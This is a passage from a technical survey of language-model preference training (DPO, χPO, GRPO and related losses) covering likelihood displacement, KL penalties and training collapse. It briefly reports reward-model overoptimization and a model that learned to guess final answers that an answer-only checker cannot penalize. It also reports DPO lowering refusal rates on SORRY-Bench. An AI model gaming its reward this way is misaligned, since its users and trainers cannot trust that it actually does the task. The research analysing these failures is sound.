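| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Models trained with HyPO wrote better summaries than models trained with DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. Their KL divergence was also lower when both were trained for five passes through the data. A penalty computed on the model's own responses therefore limits drift that the DPO loss allows.

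The experiment does not show that HyPO is better at equal KL. Rafailov and colleagues found that performance rises and then falls as KL grows, so the DPO models may have passed their peak, and an earlier checkpoint with a KL of 27 or 49 might have done as well as HyPO. Comparing the two methods at several checkpoints would show whether HyPO performs better at the same KL or only stays closer to the reference model.

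The results were more mixed on general chat, where Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the model's average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. Both methods raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. DPO's effect on quality therefore depended on the test, even though the trained model and its distance from the reference were the same in both.

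### A stronger penalty than KL

KL may be a poor safeguard because it grows slowly even when a single response becomes far more likely. If a trained model gives a 10% chance to a response whose log probability was −50 under the reference model, that response adds only about 4.8 to the reverse KL, although it has become more than $10^{20}$ times as likely.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence is a better choice. It depends on the average probability ratio itself, not on the average of its logarithm:

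$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The unlikely response in the example adds about $5 \times 10^{19}$ to this average, so a policy could hardly ever afford it.

The average ratio also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when a policy moves away from the data. Let $e(x,y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

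$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

If the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.1 and $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is 4, the average error on the trained model's responses is at most 0.2. KL gives no comparable guarantee, because a policy with a modest KL can still have a very large average ratio.

Huang and colleagues turned this into an offline method called χPO. It keeps the form of the DPO loss but replaces each $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This corresponds to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence. They also clip the difference between the two responses' scores.

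The combined penalty greatly reduces how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply that probability by up to about 22,000. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference model covers well. Unlike DPO, it does not need the reference model to cover every policy's responses. They take this as evidence that overoptimization in offline training is partly due to the algorithm's poor use of the available data, and not solely to missing information.

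The proof assumes that both responses in each pair were sampled from the reference model, that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy can represent the ideal solution. The error bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best value of $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers cannot observe.

In this section's opening table, DPO gives the same loss to the model in which only A gains probability and the model in which A and C both gain. Without clipping, the χPO losses are 0.500 and 0.544 respectively, so χPO favours the first model, which keeps more probability on A. The losses differ because the $z$ that χPO adds depends on how likely each response is, as well as on the odds between the two.

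This advantage disappears when both responses have become very unlikely, because for small $z$ the added term is close to zero and χPO behaves like DPO. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, preferred responses became about $10^{21}$ times less likely, so the added term would not restore them. Chi-squared divergence also does not distinguish "only A gains" from "only C gains", because the reference model gives A and C the same probability. The divergence protects against responses that the reference model would rarely write, but not against bad responses that the model would write often.

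### Why KL may predict forgetting better than quality

Research on forgetting appears to contradict the idea that KL is a poor basis for comparing methods. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld and colleagues, reports that models trained on a new task with reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier abilities than models trained with SFT to similar performance on that task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL between the base and trained models on the new task, regardless of the training method.

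The clearest evidence came from a small handwritten-digit task in which Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training method and the labels used for SFT. These choices changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, all the results fell on one curve. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting.

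The two findings are compatible because forgetting and response quality are different outcomes. Forgetting is a loss of abilities the starting model had, so distance from that model is a natural predictor of it. Preference training is supposed to change the model's behaviour, and whether a change improves responses depends on its direction. The three trained models in the opening example are the same distance from the reference, but a rater would judge them very differently.

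The comparison in *RL's Razor* also does not include DPO. SFT does not push down the probability of dispreferred responses, so the result does not show whether DPO's forgetting would fall on the same curve. The KL direction may differ too. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes the measure in *RL's Razor* as forward KL, from the initial model to the trained one, while Gao, Tang, Rafailov and their colleagues used reverse KL in the comparisons above.

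Even for forgetting, the relationship was weaker in a test on language models. *Retaining by Doing* measured KL on 100 examples per run and compared it with the drop in performance on other tasks. The correlation across all models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variance in those drops. The online method, GRPO, had both a smaller KL and smaller drops than SFT, so some of this correlation may reflect other differences between the methods.

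## Whether online reinforcement learning has the same failures

Online reinforcement learning reduces out-of-distribution exploitation but does not eliminate it, and it can still make good responses less likely. Fresh samples help because a response that gains probability is sampled more often in training, where a low reward can reduce its probability again. This correction fails when the reward is wrong or when training never samples the response. Even with fresh samples, penalizing a bad response can also lower the probability of a similar good one.

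### How fresh samples correct drift

In the worst case of the first three-response example, DPO leaves the preferred response A with a probability of 0.295, the dispreferred response B with 0.005 and the unseen response C with 0.7. Suppose that A is good and the other two are bad. Further DPO on the same pair never acts on C directly. Online training would correct the drift in four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and about 70% of them are C.
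2. The reward function scores the batch, and C scores below the average.
3. The update lowers C's probability and raises A's.
4. The next batch contains fewer copies of C, so the push against C weakens as C becomes rarer.

If every response has an independent score $s_y$, following the gradient of the expected reward changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d s_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's current responses. The table applies this rule twice, first with accurate rewards and then with a reward model that mistakenly gives C two points.

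| Response | Probability | Accurate reward | Rate of change in score | Mistaken reward | Rate of change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.295 | 1 | +0.208 | 1 | −0.205 |
| B | 0.005 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.008 |
| C | 0.700 | 0 | −0.207 | 2 | +0.214 |

When the rewards are accurate, C's score falls about as fast as A's rises. The same rule favours C and lowers A's score under the mistaken reward, so both failures occur even without shared parameters.

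The factor $\pi(y)$ also limits how far online training pushes down a bad response, because training rarely penalizes a response that the model rarely generates. In offline training, a dispreferred response stays in the dataset however unlikely it becomes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses an extreme case where a model trains on wrong answers from another policy with a fixed negative reward. The objective keeps improving as the model moves further from those answers, which drives their scores towards minus infinity and eventually ruins the model's output. DPO reduces its weight on a pair as the gap widens, but only slowly.

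In offline training, the probability of preferred responses can keep falling. In a DPO experiment from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified offline loss cut that figure to 4.21%, so changing the loss can interrupt the decline without fresh samples.

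### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Much of the recent evidence about displacement in online training comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and each response gets an advantage that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

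When all the tokens in a response share one advantage, training pushes their probabilities up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. PPO instead trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate the reward a partly written response will receive, so it can give different tokens different advantages.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, prove that when correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, GRPO amounts to preference optimization between the two. It therefore includes the downward push that causes displacement in DPO, although the answers it pushes down are the model's own recent ones. If two of eight answers are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and each correct answer 1.73. If six are correct, the values are −1.73 and 0.58.

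Like PPO, GRPO becomes partly off-policy when it reuses samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that a basic version of this off-policy training can converge to an inferior policy if the samples come from a poor source and nothing limits the size of the updates.

### Errors in an explicit reward

When a reward model overrates a response, training on fresh samples makes the problem worse. Each time the policy samples the response, the update raises its probability, so the policy produces it more often and reinforces it again. Gao and colleagues measured this overoptimization.

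GRPO can magnify small reward errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a reward model scores seven responses equally and the eighth 0.01 points higher, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. It would have the same advantage if the gap were ten points.

One important benefit of an explicit reward model over DPO is that developers can check it. It usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so they can sample new responses from the policy, compare the reward model's scores with human judgements, and retrain it where the two disagree.

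DPO's implicit reward offers no such independent check, because it comes from the policy's own probabilities. In the example above, C rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and A fell from 0.5 to 0.295. With $\beta = 0.1$, this drift alone gives C an implicit reward of 0.19 and A an implicit reward of −0.05, so C ranks higher.

Checking answers with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it can leave loopholes. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its correct answers to mathematics problems. Its reward dropped sharply and later recovered, but by then the model had learned to guess answers instead of working through the problems, which a checker that grades only the final answer cannot penalize.

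### Responses that training rarely samples

A response with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. In a group of eight samples, a response with a probability of 70% almost always appears, while one with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups. A one-in-a-million response has an even chance of appearing in about 700,000 samples. One such response may matter little, but many different bad responses could be common in total even if each is too rare for training to correct individually. Online training then depends on generalization, as DPO does, because a penalty on one bad response has to lower the probability of others like it.

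GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if all eight are bad. Yang (2026) faced this problem in *ANCORA* when training a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs that a formal verifier would accept. The base model succeeded on 0.4% of attempts. For a problem with that success rate, 97% of groups of eight contain only failures. Yang therefore began with SFT on the model's own verified solutions, which raised the success rate to 26.6%. At that rate, 8% of groups contain only failures.

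Training can also favor common correct answers over rare ones. Every correct answer in a group has the same advantage, so if three correct answers use one method and a fourth uses another, the common method gets three times as much total credit. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) derived this effect and proposed giving unlikely answers more credit when most of the group fails.

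They also measured how often each model produced at least one correct answer in several attempts. On tasks outside the training domain, GRPO left two of the three models worse than before training, while their modified method did better than GRPO on all three. "Outside the training domain" means other kinds of task, such as science questions, not unseen responses, so the result is evidence of forgetting rather than out-of-distribution exploitation.

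### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues found that GRPO can also leave correct answers with little or no gain in probability, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. For a correct answer $y^+$, it occurs when training improves the objective but

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y^+|x) < \log \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y^+|x) + \epsilon$$

for a small $\epsilon \ge 0$. With $\epsilon = 0$, this matches ordinary displacement for a single response. A positive $\epsilon$ also counts answers that gain only slightly, so the term covers some cases in which nothing lost probability.

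They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and DeepSeek-1.5B on problems from the AIME competition. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions that got both correct and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log probability of the correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. On DeepSeek-1.5B, the correct answers to many questions became less likely, while on the two Qwen models, the likelihood of the correct answers to many questions barely changed.

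When Deng and colleagues removed the downward pushes and trained only on correct answers, those answers generally gained much more, often several times as much, so the downward pushes caused much of the effect. They were not always harmful, though, as some correct answers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more with them than without.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were almost right. One problem asked how many odd primes are below 30. The correct response listed all nine. The wrong response followed much the same steps but left out 29 and answered eight. GRPO penalized every token in the wrong response equally, including those in the correct steps that the two responses shared.

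Deng and colleagues explained this by extending Razin and colleagues' embedding theory from pairs to groups. On DeepSeek-1.5B, a score based on their theorem identified five of the ten questions with the smallest gains, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it identified six of the ten.

Larger gains in likelihood did not produce a better model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO and 39.8% after training on correct answers only. Part of the explanation may be that the likelihood of particular correct answers is not the same as accuracy. If $P$ is the total probability of answering correctly, then averaging over the starting model's correct answers gives

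$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y^+|x)}\right] = \log\frac{P_{\mathrm{fin}}}{P_{\mathrm{init}}} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot|x,\text{correct})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(\cdot|x,\text{correct})\big)$$

If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the first term is 0.18. The average still falls if the KL term exceeds 0.18, which happens when the model switches to other correct solutions or other ways of writing them. This displacement is benign. A fall is still surprising in the single-update test, because the test measured the probability of the same answers the update had just reinforced.

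The proposed fix, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalizing each token of a wrong answer would lower the likelihood of correct answers, then reduces or removes the penalty on the most harmful tokens. In the single-update test, NTHR increased the likelihood gain of correct answers on every question, and it worked better than sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

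NTHR also had higher average benchmark accuracy than GRPO in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but some of the benchmarks are small. One extra AIME problem out of 30 accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain. The 2.4-point gain on a 3-billion-parameter model comes entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. The evidence that NTHR prevents lazy displacement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning.

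### Collapse in search agents

A search agent answers a question by writing a search query, reading the results and then either searching again or answering. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, argue that displacement can destroy such a model during GRPO training. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, a Wikipedia search tool and a reward for correct final answers. All four models they trained collapsed within 300 steps, with rewards falling to zero. In the run they describe in most detail, this happened in three phases:

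- At first, the likelihood of correct responses stayed nearly flat while the reward rose.
- From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell steadily, but the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
- After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the reward began to fall and the gradients exploded.

Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test at different stages of training the 3-billion-parameter chat model. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the likelihood of correct responses for more than half of the questions. The model's next-token predictions also became much less certain. Response length and the number of valid searches stayed almost constant, so longer responses do not explain the drop in likelihood.

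Search agents may be especially vulnerable because a wrong answer often follows a good first query. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a query that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized those queries along with everything that followed, and the likelihood of first queries fell faster than that of later actions. Eventually the model wrote random, meaningless tokens. Search results add to the problem because the model did not write them and is less confident in what it writes after reading them. According to the theory, penalizing a wrong response lowers the likelihood of correct ones more when the wrong response is unlikely, so each fall in likelihood makes the next one worse.

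To stop the decline, Deng and colleagues added a penalty on tokens whose probability had fallen since the previous version of the model. The penalty applies only to responses with non-negative advantages, and only to a query or answer whose total likelihood has fallen. They varied its weight on the 3-billion-parameter chat model:

| Weight of the penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collapse at about step 200 |
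| 0.01 | Collapse at about step 220 |
| 0.2 | No collapse in the 500 steps shown |

With the penalty, this model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter chat model's rose from 39.6% to 48.3%. The GRPO baseline figures come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gains may largely reflect longer stable training.

The penalty's success does not prove that displacement started the collapse. Other researchers blame small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, or unlikely wrong responses that receive too much weight. The penalty could also help if one of these problems started the collapse, because it keeps up the likelihood of good responses. Deng and colleagues object that neither explanation shows why PPO is more stable under similar conditions.

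PPO's stability also shows that online training can lower the probability of some outputs without collapsing. One hypothesis is that its value function helps prevent collapse by giving credit to a useful first query even when the final answer is wrong.

The two studies of lazy displacement share a lead author and several co-authors, so the second is not an independent replication. Some outside support comes from Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter theorem prover trained with GRPO. According to Yang, its developers reported an early "format collapse" and responded by randomly discarding half of the samples with negative advantages. This suggests that lowering the probability of such samples can destabilize larger models too, but it does not show that correct proofs lost probability first.

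### Training on wrong answers

Lowering the probability of wrong answers can also help a great deal. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers to MATH problems, using the correct answers, the wrong answers or both. The table shows how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

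| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Training that only penalized wrong answers nearly matched GRPO and PPO on the first attempt and beat both over 256 attempts. The probability removed from wrong answers must have gone largely to correct ones, although no update directly rewarded a correct answer.

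Zhu and colleagues explain this by noting that lowering a token's probability favours alternatives that were already likely, which also produces the squeezing effect. This helps here because many good alternatives are already likely. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

This result depends on the model. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on wrong answers only, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and it eventually produced garbled text. This kind of drift can persist even though garbled answers in fresh samples earn no reward, because there are so many possible garbled texts that making some less likely can make others more likely. On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, training on correct answers alone or wrong answers alone reduced performance, and the reward improved consistently only with both.

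Researchers also disagree about wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues blame them for lazy displacement, but *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that models learned more from them than from other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and a different training method from GRPO. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples.

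The two views are compatible if the useful information is in the few tokens where a nearly correct response goes wrong, and penalizing the other tokens causes the harm. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) supports the idea that responses with wrong final answers contain many useful steps. SFT on these responses substantially improved a 14-billion-parameter model, though less than SFT on correct responses did.

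### Accuracy results and safety

The studies of GRPO described here measured accuracy, not whether models refuse unsafe requests. Jin and colleagues included a safety test but averaged it with three other benchmarks in their main results. The main safety evidence for online training is still Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment. It did not track likelihoods, so it does not show whether displacement occurred under PPO.

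The reward probably determines whether GRPO would repeat DPO's failure on SORRY-Bench. Most of the preference pairs used for DPO contained two refusals. A reward that only distinguishes refusing from complying would give a group of eight refusals equal scores, so GRPO would make no update. A learned reward model would give the refusals slightly different scores, and GRPO would turn those small differences into full-sized updates favoring some of these nearly identical responses over others. Training on the same prompts with each kind of reward would test this prediction.

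## What the remedies show about the causes

Each proposed remedy for likelihood displacement also tests an explanation of it. If pairs of similar responses cause the failure, removing those pairs should prevent it. If the push against dispreferred responses causes it, weakening that push should help. Experiments support both predictions. But several remedies keep the probability of preferred responses high without leading to better answers, and very few remedies have been tested for their effect on safety.

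### Removing pairs of similar responses

In the embedding account, the pairs with the highest CHES scores cause the most displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on SORRY-Bench by keeping only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores, about 18 of 370. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results. When they kept more than 15%, displacement returned and refusal rates dropped again.

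A smaller amount of training cannot explain this result, because refusal rates rose. If the filtered data had only changed the models less, the rates would have stayed near their starting values.

However, filtering also raises the share of pairs that directly teach the model to refuse, because pairs with low scores tend to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. This could explain why refusal rates rose, but not why training on the full dataset lowered them. Similarity between the paired responses better explains that drop. Training on mixed pairs chosen only by their refusal labels would show whether the CHES score adds anything to the labels.

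The 15% result also suggests that pairs whose two responses share a label are not always harmful. By the earlier estimate, at most about 33 of the pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were mixed. If the 15% limit applies to that model, its filtered set of about 55 pairs included at least about 22 with a shared label. Either the responses within those pairs differed enough to make the pairs harmless, or the benefit of the mixed pairs outweighed the harm.

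### Holding up the preferred response

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the loss so that preferred responses stay likely. The simplest version adds an SFT term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

DPO-Positive, the penalized loss from *Smaug*, acts only when a preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model:

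$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each correction.

Both losses strengthen the upward push on the preferred response without changing how they treat other text. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO initially pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with a strength of 0.05 each, and the SFT term raises the upward push to 1.05. A small step on a pair can then lower the preferred response's probability only if the dispreferred response's gradient is more than 21 times as long as the preferred response's. DPO-Positive multiplies the upward push by $1 + \lambda$ when the preferred response's probability is below its reference value, and is otherwise identical to DPO.

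The three trained models from the first three-response example, which all have the same DPO loss, illustrate the difference. The losses below use $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$.

| Model | A (preferred) | C (unseen) | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Only A gains | 0.885 | 0.100 | 0.519 | 0.641 | 0.519 |
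| A and C gain | 0.590 | 0.400 | 0.519 | 1.047 | 0.519 |
| Only C gains | 0.295 | 0.700 | 0.519 | 1.740 | 0.634 |

DPO-Positive penalizes only the last model, in which A has lost probability. It gives the first two trained models the same loss, although one of them generates C four times as often. It can therefore reduce displacement without preventing out-of-distribution exploitation.

The SFT term favours the model in which only A gains, but this depends on having just three responses. With long texts, raising A's probability takes almost nothing directly from the others, and the loss contains no information about which of them are good.

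Cho and colleagues tested DPO-Positive on a small neural network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. Every prompt had one preference pair, leaving two responses unseen. DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses from losing probability but barely raised their probability, and like DPO it failed to suppress some of the unseen responses. Adding an SFT term to DPO suppressed them. The task is tiny, but the result agrees with Jian and colleagues' finding that unseen responses can gain probability without likelihood displacement.

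The SFT term comes to dominate training because its gradient keeps a constant weight, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the two responses grows. When Cho and colleagues trained for 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback, the combined DPO and SFT loss drove the probability of preferred responses towards 100%. It also moved the model far from the reference, as DPO alone did, whereas DPO-Positive kept it close.

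On SORRY-Bench, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did. One possible reason is that the term reinforces every preferred response, including compliant ones from pairs where neither response is a refusal. The SFT term's success is consistent with displacement causing the drop but does not prove it, because SFT on refusals might increase refusals whatever the cause. Running SFT without DPO on the same preferred responses would show how much of the effect comes from imitation alone.

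### Limiting the push on the dispreferred response

Weakening the downward push should help whichever account of displacement is right. Cho and colleagues did this with Bounded-DPO, which replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between zero and one, and a value of one gives ordinary DPO. Since the reference model is frozen, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. Making an already unlikely response less likely therefore hardly lowers the loss. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture halves the downward push at the start of training and cuts it to about 1% once the response has lost 99% of its probability. Over the same drop in probability, the DPO weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.39 if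 $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response's probability has not changed.

The floor also protects the preferred response. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that

$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

as long as the loss never rises during training. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a preferred response can lose at most half its probability. The guarantee is weaker for a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

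The bounded loss for the three trained models in the table is, in order, 0.634, 0.652 and 0.686. It is lowest for the model in which only A gains, but the other two still have a lower loss than the reference model. The bounded loss therefore reduces the incentive for displacement and exploitation but does not rule them out.

The preferred responses gained probability in Cho and colleagues' run on UltraFeedback, and in their small task the bounded loss suppressed the unseen responses. The bounded loss also beat DPO on IFEval and GSM8K at every value of $\lambda$ they tried, by the small margins described earlier.

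Two other remedies multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a coefficient $\gamma$ below one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \gamma\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO-Shift uses the same coefficient $\gamma$ for every pair at a given point in training. In the notation of gradient entanglement, one small step changes the preferred log probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - \gamma\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, a lower $\gamma$ leaves the preferred response with more probability, but it also weakens the push that separates the two responses, so the gap between them is smaller.

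Mouiche and Bahi instead calculate a coefficient for each pair from the current model, a method they call gradient gating:

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

The value $s$ summarizes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the dispreferred response, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the gate closes. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $\kappa = 50$. The dispreferred term keeps 99% of its strength when that mean is 0.2 and 2% when it is 0.02. Another version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.005$, and never reduces the term below 44% of its strength.

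This tests the squeezing account, which predicts the most harm when training pushes down an already unlikely response. The table gives changes in log probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's HH data. The Cal-DPO loss adds a fixed target for the implicit rewards.

| Loss | Growth in the gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
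| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reversed the fall in the probability of preferred responses and greatly reduced the fall for unrelated ones. The gap between preferred and rejected responses also grew less, so the gated models may simply have learned less. However, IPO widened the gap by 8.48, the same amount as DPO with the geometric-mean gate. Preferred responses still lost probability under IPO, and unrelated responses lost over five times as much as under gating. The gate therefore affected where the probability went as well as how far the pair separated. Gated DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

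The results still do not single out squeezing as the cause. Reducing the downward push also reduces gradient entanglement, whether or not the dispreferred response is unlikely. The gate that never removes more than 56% of the dispreferred term worked about as well on preferred responses as the one that can remove over 99%, so a moderate reduction may be enough. Gating also slows the decline of the DPO weight, which keeps the upward push on preferred responses strong for longer.

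DPO-Shift's poor result is equally hard to interpret. The gap grew slightly more than under DPO, which suggests that DPO-Shift's coefficient stayed too close to one to have much effect. The result would support gating unlikely responses over weakening every push if both methods had weakened the push by the same amount on average. A run with a single, lower coefficient for all pairs would be a fairer comparison.

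Another remedy counts against a simple version of the squeezing account. Ren and Sutherland proposed training on both preferred and dispreferred responses during SFT, so that the dispreferred ones are not unlikely when DPO begins. Mouiche and Bahi found that, with this extended SFT, preferred responses fell by 12.20 on Pythia-410M, slightly more than without it. DPO may still have pushed the dispreferred responses into the low-probability region over the five or six passes that followed. If so, extended SFT only delays the problem, and it matters more to control how DPO pushes these responses down during training.

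### Replacing the KL divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* traces displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Reverse KL uses $f(t) = t \log t$. The DPO derivation also works for other functions whose slope $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. In the resulting loss, a response's implicit reward is $\beta f'(z)$, where $z$ is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model.

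The argument considers a weaker version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. This version leads to exactly the same preference loss as the full objective, so the loss cannot reveal whether anything restrains the unseen responses. Moving probability to an unseen response costs nothing under the weaker objective. If at least one unseen response has a reward as high as any response in the dataset, the optimal policy satisfies

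$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \le c\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

for every response $y$ in the dataset, where $c \le 1$ is the point at which $f$ reaches its minimum. For $t \log t$, that point is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so preferred and dispreferred responses alike lose at least 63% of their probability. The function behind χPO, the chi-squared method discussed earlier, has its minimum at about 0.57. The paper calls a function displacement-resistant if its minimum is at one or higher and proposes $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at one. It calls the resulting method SquaredPO.

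The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the paper acknowledges. With $c = 1$, the result no longer implies that the responses must lose probability, but they still can.

A deeper problem with the condition is that the same loss can meet it or fail it, depending on which $f$ is used to write the loss. Adding a multiple of $t - 1$ to $f$ moves the minimum but leaves the divergence unchanged, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. It also adds the same constant to every implicit reward, and this constant cancels in the loss. For example, $t \log t - t + 1$ has its minimum at one, so it counts as displacement-resistant, yet it produces the ordinary DPO loss. Similarly, adding a positive multiple of $t - 1$ to SquaredPO's function moves its minimum below one without changing the loss. The location of the minimum therefore cannot explain why the two losses behave differently.

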